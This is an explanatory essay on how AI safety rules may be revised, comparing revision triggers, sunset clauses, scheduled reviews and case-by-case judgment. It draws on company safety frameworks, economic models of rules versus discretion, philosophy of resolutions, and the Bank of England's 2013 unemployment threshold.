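# Revising AI safety rules: triggers set in advance, expiry dates and scheduled reviews compared with case-by-case judgment

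## What are the ways of deciding when a safety rule may change?

A *safety rule* is a standing limit or requirement on what a person, company or state does with artificial intelligence (AI), meant to reduce severe harm. For example, a company may forbid its staff to release a model before a round of tests, a legislature may order developers to report accidents, and a small clinic may decide never to let an AI system alter a prescription.

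AI safety rules age quickly because people write them around what current systems can do, and that changes within months. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on advanced AI, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law also requires a state department to consider every year, starting by January 2027, whether that definition still fits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once allowed three months of improvements to a model between full rounds of safety testing, and in 2024 it extended this to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the short interval had pushed teams to test more often but less well.

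That explanation is plausible, but the change also made Anthropic's own work easier, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each consideration mattered. The people who know best whether a rule still fits are often the people it constrains, so it helps to decide how a rule may change before anyone wants to change it. A *revision rule* sets out when another rule may change, who may change it, and how.

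Many of the written examples come from *frontier safety frameworks*, which are AI companies' published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023. In a typical framework, the company describes a harm it fears, such as an AI system helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability at which it commits to stronger protections, and tests its models against that level. The protections may include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a halt to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, and all twelve included something about updating the document. The frameworks began as voluntary policies,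 but California now requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with one.

### A rule and the rule for changing it

Suppose a company uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its safety rule is that no agent may change production systems, the live computers its customers depend on, without a human's approval. The revision rule could be one more sentence saying that the chief technology officer may amend the safety rule with the board's consent. Without that sentence, the company still has a revision rule in practice, probably that whoever runs the company can change the safety rule as they like.

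A written rule for revising a safety policy is only as firm as the procedure for changing that rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the company's safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. This procedure is part of the policy, so the same people could change it too.

A *waiver* is permission to depart from a rule in one case without revising its text. For example, if the company's systems fail one night while the only approver is on a plane, the chief technology officer might let an agent make the repair alone.

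### Thresholds that call for action and triggers that reopen the rule

Safety frameworks contain many "if" statements, which serve two different purposes. Most set action thresholds, which require protection Y if the model can do X. For example, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. When a model crosses this threshold, OpenAI applies the existing rule without changing it.

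A *revision trigger* is an observation, named in advance, that opens a rule to change or changes it outright. The agent rule could have both devices:

- *Action threshold:* if an agent can alter more than a thousand servers with one command, two people must approve the command.
- *Revision trigger:* if human reviewers go through 10,000 of an agent's requests in a row without rejecting one, the safety committee must decide within thirty days whether minor changes still need approval.

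A California law requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and, in a separate item, "any criteria that trigger updates" to their frameworks.

A single event can serve both purposes. The technology company G42 has committed, in a passage that METR quotes, to add a more advanced threshold to its framework once a model reaches an existing one. Anthropic made a looser commitment in 2025, to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the level above High. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

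Confusing the two devices can mislead the public. When a company's model crosses a threshold, the company can add the protection it committed to, or it can move the threshold. Either way, it can truthfully say publicly that it followed its framework, and a reader who does not check whether the text changed will miss the difference.

### Four ways, two differences

Trigger, sunset clause, scheduled review and discretionary review differ in what starts a revision and in what happens to the rule if nobody acts.

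A revision trigger starts a review of a rule when a specified event is observed, such as an agent making 10,000 requests in a row without a rejection. If a reviewer rejects the 9,000th request, the count returns to zero and the approval rule stays in place. The trigger avoids arguments about when to review the rule, but the review never starts if nobody keeps the count. The company could also make the revision automatic, so that minor changes stop needing approval once the count reaches 10,000, even if no committee has considered the rule and nobody is paying attention.

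A *sunset clause* sets a date on which a rule lapses unless someone renews it. For example, the approval rule might end on 31 December 2027 unless the board votes to extend it. If the board forgot or the vote was tied, agents could then alter production systems without human approval. But if the clause applied instead to a trial that let agents make minor changes alone, failing to renew it would restore the need for human approval.

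A *scheduled review* requires those responsible for a rule to re-examine it on a fixed date, but the rule stays in force unless they change it. For example, the safety committee might review the approval rule every January. If the committee doesn't meet or can't agree, the rule stays as it was.

Under *discretionary review*, those in charge revise a rule whenever they judge it right, for any reason. The chief technology officer could drop the approval rule because a customer complained about delays, or double the number of approvers after a near miss. Because no one is required to review the rules, one that nobody thinks about can stay in place for years. Economists have formally studied whether it is better to leave people this free or to constrain them.

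| Way | What starts a revision | What happens if nobody acts | The agent rule as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision trigger | A pre-agreed observation | The rule stands, unless the trigger is automatic | 10,000 requests without a rejection put the rule before the committee |
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule lapses | The rule ends on 31 December 2027 unless the board renews it |
| Scheduled review | A date | The rule stands | The committee re-examines the rule every January |
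| Discretionary review | The judgment of those in charge | The rule stands | The chief technology officer may change the rule at any time |

A sunset clause and a scheduled review can require the same people to decide on the same day whether to keep a rule. The only difference is that, if they reach no decision, the rule expires under a sunset clause but stays in force under a scheduled review. This matters most where agreement is hard to reach, as in a divided legislature or on a board with a product launch due that week.

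### Why real policies mix the four

Five of the twelve companies in METR's survey committed to revisiting their frameworks at fixed intervals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon said they would do so at least once a year, Microsoft planned a discussion every six months, and G42 planned an annual external review. The clauses METR quotes from the other seven contain no dates. Naver, the South Korean internet company, wrote only that it would update its framework continuously, and Meta only that it expected to update its own in the future. None of the quoted clauses makes a framework expire, so the rules stay in place if the companies do nothing, though most also reserve broad power to change them at any time.

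Several AI safety frameworks combine scheduled reviews with triggers set in advance. Google DeepMind will update its framework yearly, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has materially weakened. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies on complying with the EU's AI Act, is similar. A company that signs it must reassess its framework on such grounds or every twelve months, whichever comes sooner. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, also relies on case-by-case judgment. It provides for an assessment every twelve months and lists developments that may prompt an update, including changes in law, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI's legal staff weigh these developments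 and decide which updates the document needs, and board-level bodies oversee the material ones.

Triggers, scheduled reviews and case-by-case judgment are worth combining because each fails in different situations. A trigger catches only what people foresaw when they wrote it. A yearly review will pick up slow drift that no single observation would reveal, but it may come ten months after a surprise. People using their judgment can respond to the surprise the same day, but the quality of their decision depends entirely on who they are and what pressure they are under. The methods also overlap. A trigger such as "reasonable grounds to believe" still requires someone at the company to decide whether the grounds exist, though a count of 10,000 requests leaves much less room for judgment.

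### Loosening and tightening

There is a decent case for making it harder to *loosen* a rule (permit more than before) than to *tighten* it (permit less). A company that wrongly adds a second approver loses some hours of work and can reverse the decision the next week, but if it wrongly removes the only approver, an agent may wipe out customer records before anyone notices. A company also usually gains speed or money by loosening its own rule, so its assurance that the change is safe deserves less weight than it would if the company stood to lose from the change.

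The company might therefore let any senior engineer tighten the agent rule on the spot, but require *external sign-off*, meaning approval by someone outside the company, to loosen it. Real policies have milder versions of this. Magic, a company that develops AI for coding, may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that stronger models are safe to spread freely, but only with its board's approval and input from outside advisers. This is weaker than external sign-off because the board can overrule the advisers. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic focuses on the reasons for a change instead, saying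 it will strive not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it failed to reach them. Microsoft, by contrast, expects that scientific advances may add or remove requirements, and has the same officer review both kinds of update.

One objection to asymmetric procedures is that stricter rules are not always safer. Anthropic's three-month testing interval was stricter on paper, but the company says it made the testing worse. Another objection is that many revisions are hard to classify as stricter or looser. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its framework and gave AI self-improvement its own category, which made the document looser in one place and arguably tighter in another. Anthropic described a set of edits in April 2026 as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it defines one threshold.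 Someone has to decide which procedure applies to such changes, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to call a loosening a clarification.

Rules can also weaken without a formal decision. The approver of the agent's requests starts to accept them in batches of fifty, and the emergency waiver becomes the usual practice on weekends. After a year the text still requires human approval, but nobody is really giving it. This is *quiet erosion*, the weakening of a rule by small steps that are unannounced or unexplained. The usual remedy is a *revision log*, a dated record of each change, with its reason and who approved it. Anthropic (2026) publishes earlier versions of its policy with marked-up copies that show what changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains an archive of former goals, including one on testing its own safeguards that the company completed on 6 October 2026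 and removed from its roadmap on 19 October. A log of changes to the text would not show that an approver had stopped reading the requests, because the text would be the same.

### The two errors

A revision rule can go wrong by keeping a safety rule that no longer fits or by dropping one that still does. In 2024, Anthropic thought one of its own rules no longer fit. The rule required stronger protections once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and the company concluded that this level did not call for them. If it was right, keeping the threshold would have taken money and staff away from risks that needed them more.

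The opposite mistake, dropping a rule that is still needed, is harder to foresee because a rule that works can seem unnecessary. Ten thousand approvals without a rejection may mean that the agent is reliable, or that the reviewers stopped checking partway through. Remedies for one mistake also make the other more likely. A sunset clause, for example, helps prevent people from keeping an outdated rule out of habit, but it also makes it easy to lose a good one by oversight.

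The people in charge of a safety rule hear more about the delays it causes than about the harm it prevents. When a rule requires a human to approve an AI agent's changes, engineers who wait twenty minutes for an approval complain that same day. If the company drops the rule, the complaints stop, and it may be a long time before an agent makes a change that a human would have refused.

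## When is it better to bind a future reviser than to trust their judgment?

In 1977, two economists described how a free and well-meaning decision-maker can reliably do worse than one bound by a rule. Until then, according to Fischer (1988), an objection had held back the case for binding central banks. A reviser who is free to choose can always choose what a rule would have required, so it seemed that freedom could never turn out worse than a rule.

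### Time inconsistency

A plan is *time inconsistent* when it is best at the outset but stops being the best choice once the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the best the government can then do is protect them with dams and levees. People who expect this protection build on the plain and the government pays for the dams, so sensible decisions add up to a bad result. If people had known that no dams would come, they would have built elsewhere.

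Their main case was inflation. A central bank can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. But workers and firms come to expect this and build it into their wages and prices, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. Most people already accept the argument for binding in the case of patents. Once a drug exists, the public would gain most if any firm could copy it, but governments keep the patent in force because otherwise fewer firms would develop new drugs.

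The mathematics shows when the problem arises. Let S measure how well society does, and let π₂ be the government's policy in the later of two periods. People choose x₁ in the earlier period and x₂ in the later one, and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how they choose. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks the best π₂ from there. A government that plans ahead also takes this term into account:

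(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign is how much people's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect later. The part in square brackets is how much a change in that behaviour matters to society. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting and deciding freely.

An AI company could easily get into the flood-plain situation. Suppose its safety rule forbids releasing a model until the company has secured the model's weights against theft. If engineers expect management to relax the rule once the model is finished, they will put off the security work. When the launch date arrives, the weights will still not be secure, and relaxing the rule may be the best option left. By contrast, if the company corrects a threshold because it mismeasured a model's abilities, the prospect of that correction probably didn't affect what anyone did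 beforehand, so time inconsistency is no reason to forbid it.

Kydland and Prescott did not think policymakers were "stupid or evil", but they still recommended binding them with simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also suggested making the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Two years is too long for AI rules, but a sixty-day delay would still keep a company from loosening a rule in the week of a launch.

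A rule can bind a future reviser and still adapt to circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as never paying for flood relief, from rules that set out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. A revision trigger is one way to make a safety rule of the second kind.

### Overriding a rule at a price

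A rule can also let the reviser break it but penalize them for doing so. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restates a result she derived in 1992 about a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss or overrule the banker but suffers political damage if it does. In ordinary times that damage would outweigh the benefit, so the banker keeps inflation low. When an extreme shock hits, the banker gives way just enough that the government has no reason to act. The government therefore never dismisses the banker, but its power to do so makes policy flexible when flexibility matters most.

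The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who may override a safety rule but must explain the decision to the board and the public within a day. If having to explain has no consequences for the executive, the rule is only advice, but if it would certainly end the executive's career, nobody will override the rule even in a real emergency. The consequences should be serious enough that an override is worthwhile in rare cases but not in ordinary ones.

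In Lohmann's account, the deterrent to an override is an audience that notices it and can punish it. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small audience of specialists, who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. Voters can punish a government much harder, but few can tell a justified departure from an excuse. AI companies probably face a similar difficulty, since few people read safety frameworks closely enough to judge a change, and those who do have little power over the companies.

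Trade law gives a more formal version. Under World Trade Organization agreements, governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but they must show that circumstances justify going above it. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, model this as a way to save the expense of checking every decision. An escape clause also gives people a procedure to follow when they can't or won't keep to a rule, and leaving it out does not guarantee that they will obey. Halac and Yared (2014) note that some countries' budget rules contain escape clauses, while France and Germany abandoned their budget rules less formally in 2003.

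### A worked comparison

Time inconsistency can cause problems even when a reviser wants exactly what the public wants. Many revisers want something slightly different, a problem economists study as delegation. A *principal*, who has the authority to decide, considers how much freedom to give an *agent* who knows more but has other preferences. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, credit Holmström's papers of 1977 and 1984 with treating this as the choice of a set of permitted decisions. Holmström proved that a best set exists but did not work out what it looks like. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, the agent always wants a decision larger than the principal's ideal by a fixed amount b, the *bias*, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal.

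This example uses the same measure of loss, with invented numbers. A company's safety rule sets how many hours of testing a model needs before release. The right number varies between models, with an average of 100 hours and a standard deviation of s = 10 hours, so the variance s² is 100. The loss is the square of the error, so a rule that is five hours off produces a loss of 25.

With a fixed rule of 100 hours, the average loss is s², or 100. The company could instead tie the hours to an indicator, such as a model's score on a quick preliminary test. If the indicator correlates at r with the right number of hours, using it optimally reduces the average loss to s²(1 − r²), which is 36 when r = 0.8. The company could also leave the decision to a well-informed reviser who always knows the right number but always sets the rule b hours below it, in which case the loss is b².

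| Way of setting the hours | Average loss | With r = 0.8 | With r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | s² | 100 | 100 |
| Trigger tied to an indicator | s²(1 − r²) | 36 | 75 |
| Well-informed reviser with bias b | b² | b² | b² |
| Judgment beats the trigger if | b < s√(1 − r²) | b is below 6 | b is below about 8.7 |

A reviser who cuts four hours from every test does better than the trigger in both cases, but one who cuts seven hours does better only when the indicator is poor. Because the formula squares the correlation, a mediocre indicator with a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the loss.

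The figure of 36 also understates the loss from real triggers, because it is based on hours that move smoothly with the indicator. A typical trigger changes a rule once, when the indicator crosses a line. If the rule has two settings and switches between them when the indicator passes its average, the loss at r = 0.8 is about 59, assuming that both quantities follow a bell curve. Judgment then does better if its bias is below about 7.7.

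The company can do better still by giving the reviser freedom within a limit. Suppose the right number of hours is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120, and the reviser's bias is 6. With complete freedom the loss is 36. If the company sets a floor of 86 hours and leaves the rest to the reviser, the loss falls to 28.8. The floor helps because, without it, the reviser would choose 74 hours when the right number is 80, and 74 is too low for any model. Alonso and Matouschek reach the same conclusion in a more general model, where complete delegation is never optimal and, when the bias is small, a simple limit is best for almost all distributions of circumstances. Their later paper, *Optimal delegation* (2008), likewise finds that the best set of permitted decisions is an unbroken range when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

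### What the comparison leaves out

Squaring the error treats ten hours too little testing as no worse than ten hours too much. With a dangerous model, too little testing could be far worse, and this reviser errs in that direction. If too little testing were four times as bad as too much, the loss for a reviser with a bias of 4 would rise from 16 to 64. The trigger errs equally often in both directions, so its loss would rise from 36 to 90, and judgment would be better only if the bias were below about 4.7. The company could lower the trigger's loss by shifting it towards more testing.

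An average is also a poor guide when harm is irreversible. A company that under-tests an ordinary product can fix the fault and do better next time. But if one release in a hundred could do permanent damage, a good record on the other ninety-nine does not make up for it.

The example generously assumes that the reviser always knows the right answer. If the reviser's estimates are typically off by five hours in either direction, the variance of those errors adds 25 to the loss. A reviser with a bias of 4 then has a loss of 41, which is worse than the trigger's. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, found that when a biased agent may also know nothing, the best set of permitted decisions can have a gap in the middle, so a single floor or cap is no longer always best.

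The company in the example also knows how biased its reviser is, but a real board can only guess. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that, in this situation, a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should offer every agent the same discretion up to a cap, rather than try to sort the more biased agents from the less biased.

For the trigger, the correlation r may not last. If people gain when an indicator reaches a certain value, they will learn to move it without changing what it is meant to measure, and r will fall. Finally, nobody in the example acts in advance on a forecast of the revision, so an unbiased reviser loses nothing. The government in the flood-plain story is also unbiased, yet it ends up paying for dams. A low b is therefore enough to justify trusting a reviser only where other people's earlier choices don't depend on what they expect the reviser to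 do.

### The case for judgment

The correlation r describes how an indicator performed in familiar circumstances. Lohmann wants institutions to make credible commitments, but insists that they will meet events nobody planned for, such as German unification or the Asian currency crisis. In such cases people can't work out the odds because they don't know which variables matter. A company that wrote its triggers around what a chatbot might tell a user could have no indicator for what a group of AI agents might do together.

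Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it leaves some circumstances unaddressed, because the parties could not foresee them or found it impractical to write them all down. Halac and Yared argue that constitutional limits on government budgets likewise cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be optimal. Discretion may also lead people to learn more. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving an agent more effective control over decisions encourages initiative, though the principal loses control. A safety team that can act on what it finds has much more reason to look for problems than one whose only job is to report when a counter reaches 10,000.

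Philosophers have made a more basic complaint, that it is irrational to follow a rule when you know that breaking it would be better. Suppose a moral rule, such as keeping promises, gives the best results in 99% of cases, and you have worked out that this case is in the other 1%. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) called it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey anyway. He compared it to a navigator who has done a long calculation that always gives the ship's true position, but foolishly trusts an almanac that is right 99 times in 100.

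This is a strong objection to anyone who defends a safety rule merely because it is the rule. But Smart limited the objection to people who have good reason to trust their own calculations. A navigator who is prone to mistakes might do better to use the almanac. Someone deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate their own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to the children, and may do better to follow the ordinary rule. Smart's disagreement with defenders of rules is therefore narrower in practice than it sounds, and depends largely on how often people are right when they believe they have found an exception.

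Even careful revisers can be wrong most of the times they break a rule. If a rule is right in 99% of 10,000 decisions, 100 are real exceptions. Suppose a reviser recognises all 100 but also mistakes 2% of the ordinary cases for exceptions, which adds another 198. About two-thirds of the reviser's departures from the rule are then mistakes. Someone who always followed the rule would make only 100 mistakes, so the reviser does better only by misjudging fewer than about 1% of the ordinary cases. A navigator with a calculation to check may manage that, but it would be hard for a board weighing a new kind of risk.

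Smart also separated whether an act is right from whether others should praise it. In one example, a man on a desert island promises his dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but after his rescue he gives it to a hospital. Smart thought this could be the most rational thing for the man to do, and that it would still be rational for others to condemn him if they found out. Likewise, a chief executive could be right to break a safety rule in an emergency, and the board could still be right to demand an explanation. Lohmann prefers an audience that waives the penalty when breaking the rule was justified, which requires the audience to be able to recognise such cases.

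### When reconsidering is reasonable

Some revisions are reasonable and others are not. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton offers a way to tell them apart for individuals. Holton calls an intention a *resolution* if a person forms it partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. For example, someone makes a resolution when they decide to work this evening, knowing they will be tempted to do something else. They show weakness of will if they *unreasonably* revise the resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat.

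Both parts of that definition exclude some changes of mind. A person who planned to eat in one restaurant and then prefers another is at worst fickle, because the plan was not meant to help them resist the second restaurant. It can also be reasonable to drop a resolution. Holton imagines resolving, out of curiosity, to go two days without water. If after one day the thirst is far worse than expected, carrying on would be mere stubbornness. Nor is it weakness of will to drop a resolution after coming to believe that it rested on a false premise, even if the new belief is unreasonable. The exception is when the belief is a rationalisation produced by the desires that the resolution was supposed to defeat.

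This suggests asking what pressure a safety rule was meant to withstand. If a company wrote a testing rule to keep itself from rushing a release, a rival's launch is a poor reason to relax it, because the rule was written to resist that kind of pressure. Evidence that the tests do not detect the danger is a better reason. Anthropic's reason for dropping its threshold on self-copying was of this second kind, but an outsider would still want to know whether the company began to doubt the threshold before or after it became inconvenient.

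Timing matters because people who face temptation often come to believe that giving in is right. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) quotes Holton's remark that temptation often works "not simply by overcoming one's better judgement, but by corrupting one's judgement". Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, in which a person's wish for a conclusion affects how they look for and weigh evidence. It can produce the bias b in the worked comparison even when no one intends to deceive.

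Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, so the model has a 20% chance of passing a single run. If staff who are keen to release the model accept a pass at once, but treat a failure as a possible fault in the test and run it again, that chance rises to 36%, assuming the two runs are independent. The error comes from checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Each person involved could still defend what they did, because rechecking a surprising result is good practice.

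Motivated reasoning also makes the bias vary over time. A reviser might have a bias of 2 in a quiet month and 12 in the week before a launch. If a tenth of revisions happen in launch weeks, the average loss from trusting judgment is 18, compared with 36 for the trigger. If half of them do, the average loss from judgment rises to 74. The second pattern seems more likely, because people tend to ask for a change when a rule is getting in their way. A company that trusts its reviser's judgment can reduce the problem by having the reviser make decisions early, before anyone knows which product a rule will delay.

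It is less clear that resolving in advance to be careful about revisions will help. In later work, Holton describes a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation deflect the first. Liberman objects that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the similar problem that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that further reasons for holding firm will not be enough. A company's revision rule has much the same weakness as Holton's second intention when the people who want to loosen the safety rule can also rewrite the revision rule. An organisation has one advantage over a person, though, because it can give the decision to someone who does not feel the temptation.

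## How is a revision trigger written, and how does it fail?

A revision trigger only works if people who dislike the result can't easily dispute whether it has been met. The earlier trigger for the AI agent's approval rule, 10,000 requests in a row without a rejection, gives an exact number but leaves a lot undefined.

### The parts of a trigger

The *observation* in this example is a run of requests that no reviewer rejected. It is a proxy for how often the agent asks to do something harmful, which nobody can observe directly. If nothing goes wrong in n independent tries, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. So 10,000 requests without a rejection suggest that fewer than 0.03% are harmful, provided the reviewers reject every harmful request. If they catch only one in ten, the same record is compatible with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 changes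 a day could make three harmful ones a day once the company drops the approval rule.

Whoever writes the trigger should therefore also specify how to measure the observation. The company could slip known bad requests into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Measurement matters just as much for tests of AI models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on its semi-private tasks with its standard harness, the software that lets a model take notes and act. A trigger set at 80% would have fired on OpenAI's figure but not on ARC Prize's.

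Choosing the *level* is harder than it looks, because benchmark scores are a poor ruler. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that they can show which of two models is better but not by how much. The level also has to leave time to act. If a rule stops being safe when the indicator reaches T, the indicator rises by g a month, and the organisation needs d months to respond, the trigger belongs at:

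T − g × d

A trigger may need to be set well below the score a company wants to act before, because scores can rise a lot while the company changes the rule. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best AI score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, an average of 6.6 points a month. At that rate, scores rise about 20 points in three months, so a company that needed three months to change a rule and wanted to finish before models reached 80% should have set its trigger at about 60%. If the scores followed an S-shaped curve, they rose fastest in the middle, and the trigger should have been nearer 50%.

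A single reading can also cross a line by chance, so a trigger needs to specify how long the reading must stay over it. Suppose noise pushes a monthly reading over the line 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 46%. Requiring two readings in a row cuts that chance to under 3%, if the errors are independent, but delays a justified alarm by a month.

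Someone must certify that the trigger's conditions have been met. If the engineers who want to end the approval rule also count the rejections, they will decide whether to include a request that a reviewer sent back with a question.

The last part of a trigger is the *consequence*. If the trigger only opens a review, it should also specify what happens if the safety committee does not decide within its thirty days.

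### Signposts and pathways

Military planners worked on much of this decades ago. *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993) described a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. It came out two years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the opponent the Army had planned around. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, then pick out those that are *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan would need major changes if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning that plausible events could make them fail.

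In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's later book on the method, planners then choose *signposts* for each such assumption. These are events or measurements that would show the assumption weakening. Planners also plan actions to keep the assumption true and others to prepare for its failure.

The agent rule also has a load-bearing assumption, that a reviewer can understand what a request would do. A signpost for its failure would be reviewers approving requests faster than anyone could read them. That would be a reason to tighten the rule, whereas the count of 10,000 can only be a reason to loosen it. People who write triggers because a rule annoys them will probably think only of triggers for loosening it.

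Water engineers took the idea further because they build things that last a century without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed mapping possible actions and the routes between them. Each action works until conditions reach a point where it no longer meets its objective. A dike might reach that point in 2060 if the sea rises quickly, or in 2100 if it rises slowly. Planners therefore tie the switch to the condition rather than the year, and set the trigger early enough to leave time to build whatever comes next.

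The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012 to protect London from flooding. The Environment Agency laid out several possible courses of action to the end of the century, without fixing a date for replacing the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that keep storm surges out of the city. It chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and committed to reviewing the plan regularly. After the first full review, in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the barrier by fifteen years, to 2050.

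The barrier also shows why a trigger needs more than a count. The Environment Agency wants to close it no more than about fifty times a year, because frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, and it reached fifty in the winter of 2013–14. If "fifty closures in a year" had been the trigger for building a new barrier, planners would have started a very large project that spring. But 41 of those closures were because of rivers swollen by rain, not the tides that a rising sea makes worse, and the barrier closed only a handful of times over the next few years.

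### The Bank of England's 7%

In August 2013 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it would not consider raising Bank Rate, its main interest rate, until unemployment fell to 7%. Bank Rate had been at 0.5% since 2009. The economy was starting to recover, and the Bank wanted households and firms to spend without fearing an early rise. The 7% threshold was a revision trigger for the rule of holding the rate, and the Bank had to replace it within about six months.

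The committee also named three *knockouts*, conditions that would end the promise early. In the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), they are:

- the committee thinks inflation is more likely than not to be at least half a point above its 2% target in 18 to 24 months;
- the public's expectations of inflation in the medium term are no longer under control;
- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judges that low rates threaten financial stability in a way that regulators cannot contain by other means.

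This was careful drafting by the standards of most AI safety frameworks. An independent statistics office measured unemployment as a three-month average. The knockouts covered dangers that unemployment would not reveal, and a separate committee judged whether one of them had been breached, although the Governor, Carney, chaired both committees. If unemployment reached 7% or a knockout was breached, the Bank had only to reconsider its policy. Carney said when he launched the policy that the knockouts would prompt the Bank to reconsider rather than trigger a rise in interest rates, and the Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) likewise ruled out any presumption that a breach would lead to an immediate rise.

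The weak point was the Bank's forecast of how quickly unemployment would fall. Unemployment stood at 7.8%. Reaching 7% would require about 750,000 new jobs, according to City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, and the Bank expected this to take about three years. In January 2014, less than six months after the announcement, official figures showed unemployment at 7.1%.

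Firms had hired much faster than the Bank expected, while output per worker barely grew. Carney had considered this possibility at the launch and called the threshold robust to it. If productivity picked up, unemployment would fall slowly and rates could stay low for longer. Otherwise, unemployment would fall quickly, the economy would have less room to grow without inflation, and rates would rise sooner. Unemployment did fall quickly, but inflation and pay growth stayed weak. This suggested that the economy still had room to grow, so the committee saw no case for raising rates.

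On 12 February 2014, before unemployment had reached 7%, the Bank replaced the guidance. It estimated that spare capacity, the amount the economy could grow without pushing up inflation, was between 1% and 1.5% of GDP. It said it would aim to use this up before raising rates, judge progress from a wide range of indicators, and make any rises gradual. Anyone could check whether unemployment had reached 7%, but the new guidance relied on the Bank's own judgment, because nobody outside the Bank can observe spare capacity and economists disagree about how to estimate it.

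The US Federal Reserve had a very similar experience. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) sorts promises about future interest rates into open-ended ones, ones with a date, and ones with an economic threshold. The Fed tried all three. It promised low rates for "an extended period", then until mid-2013, and later extended that date twice, finally to mid-2015. In December 2012 it switched to a threshold, promising to keep rates near zero at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that inflation remained in check. Its officials expected this to last until about mid-2015, but by February 2014 unemployment was down to 6.7%, partly because many people had stopped looking for work. In March 2014 the Fed replaced the threshold with a broad assessment of jobs, inflation and financial conditions.

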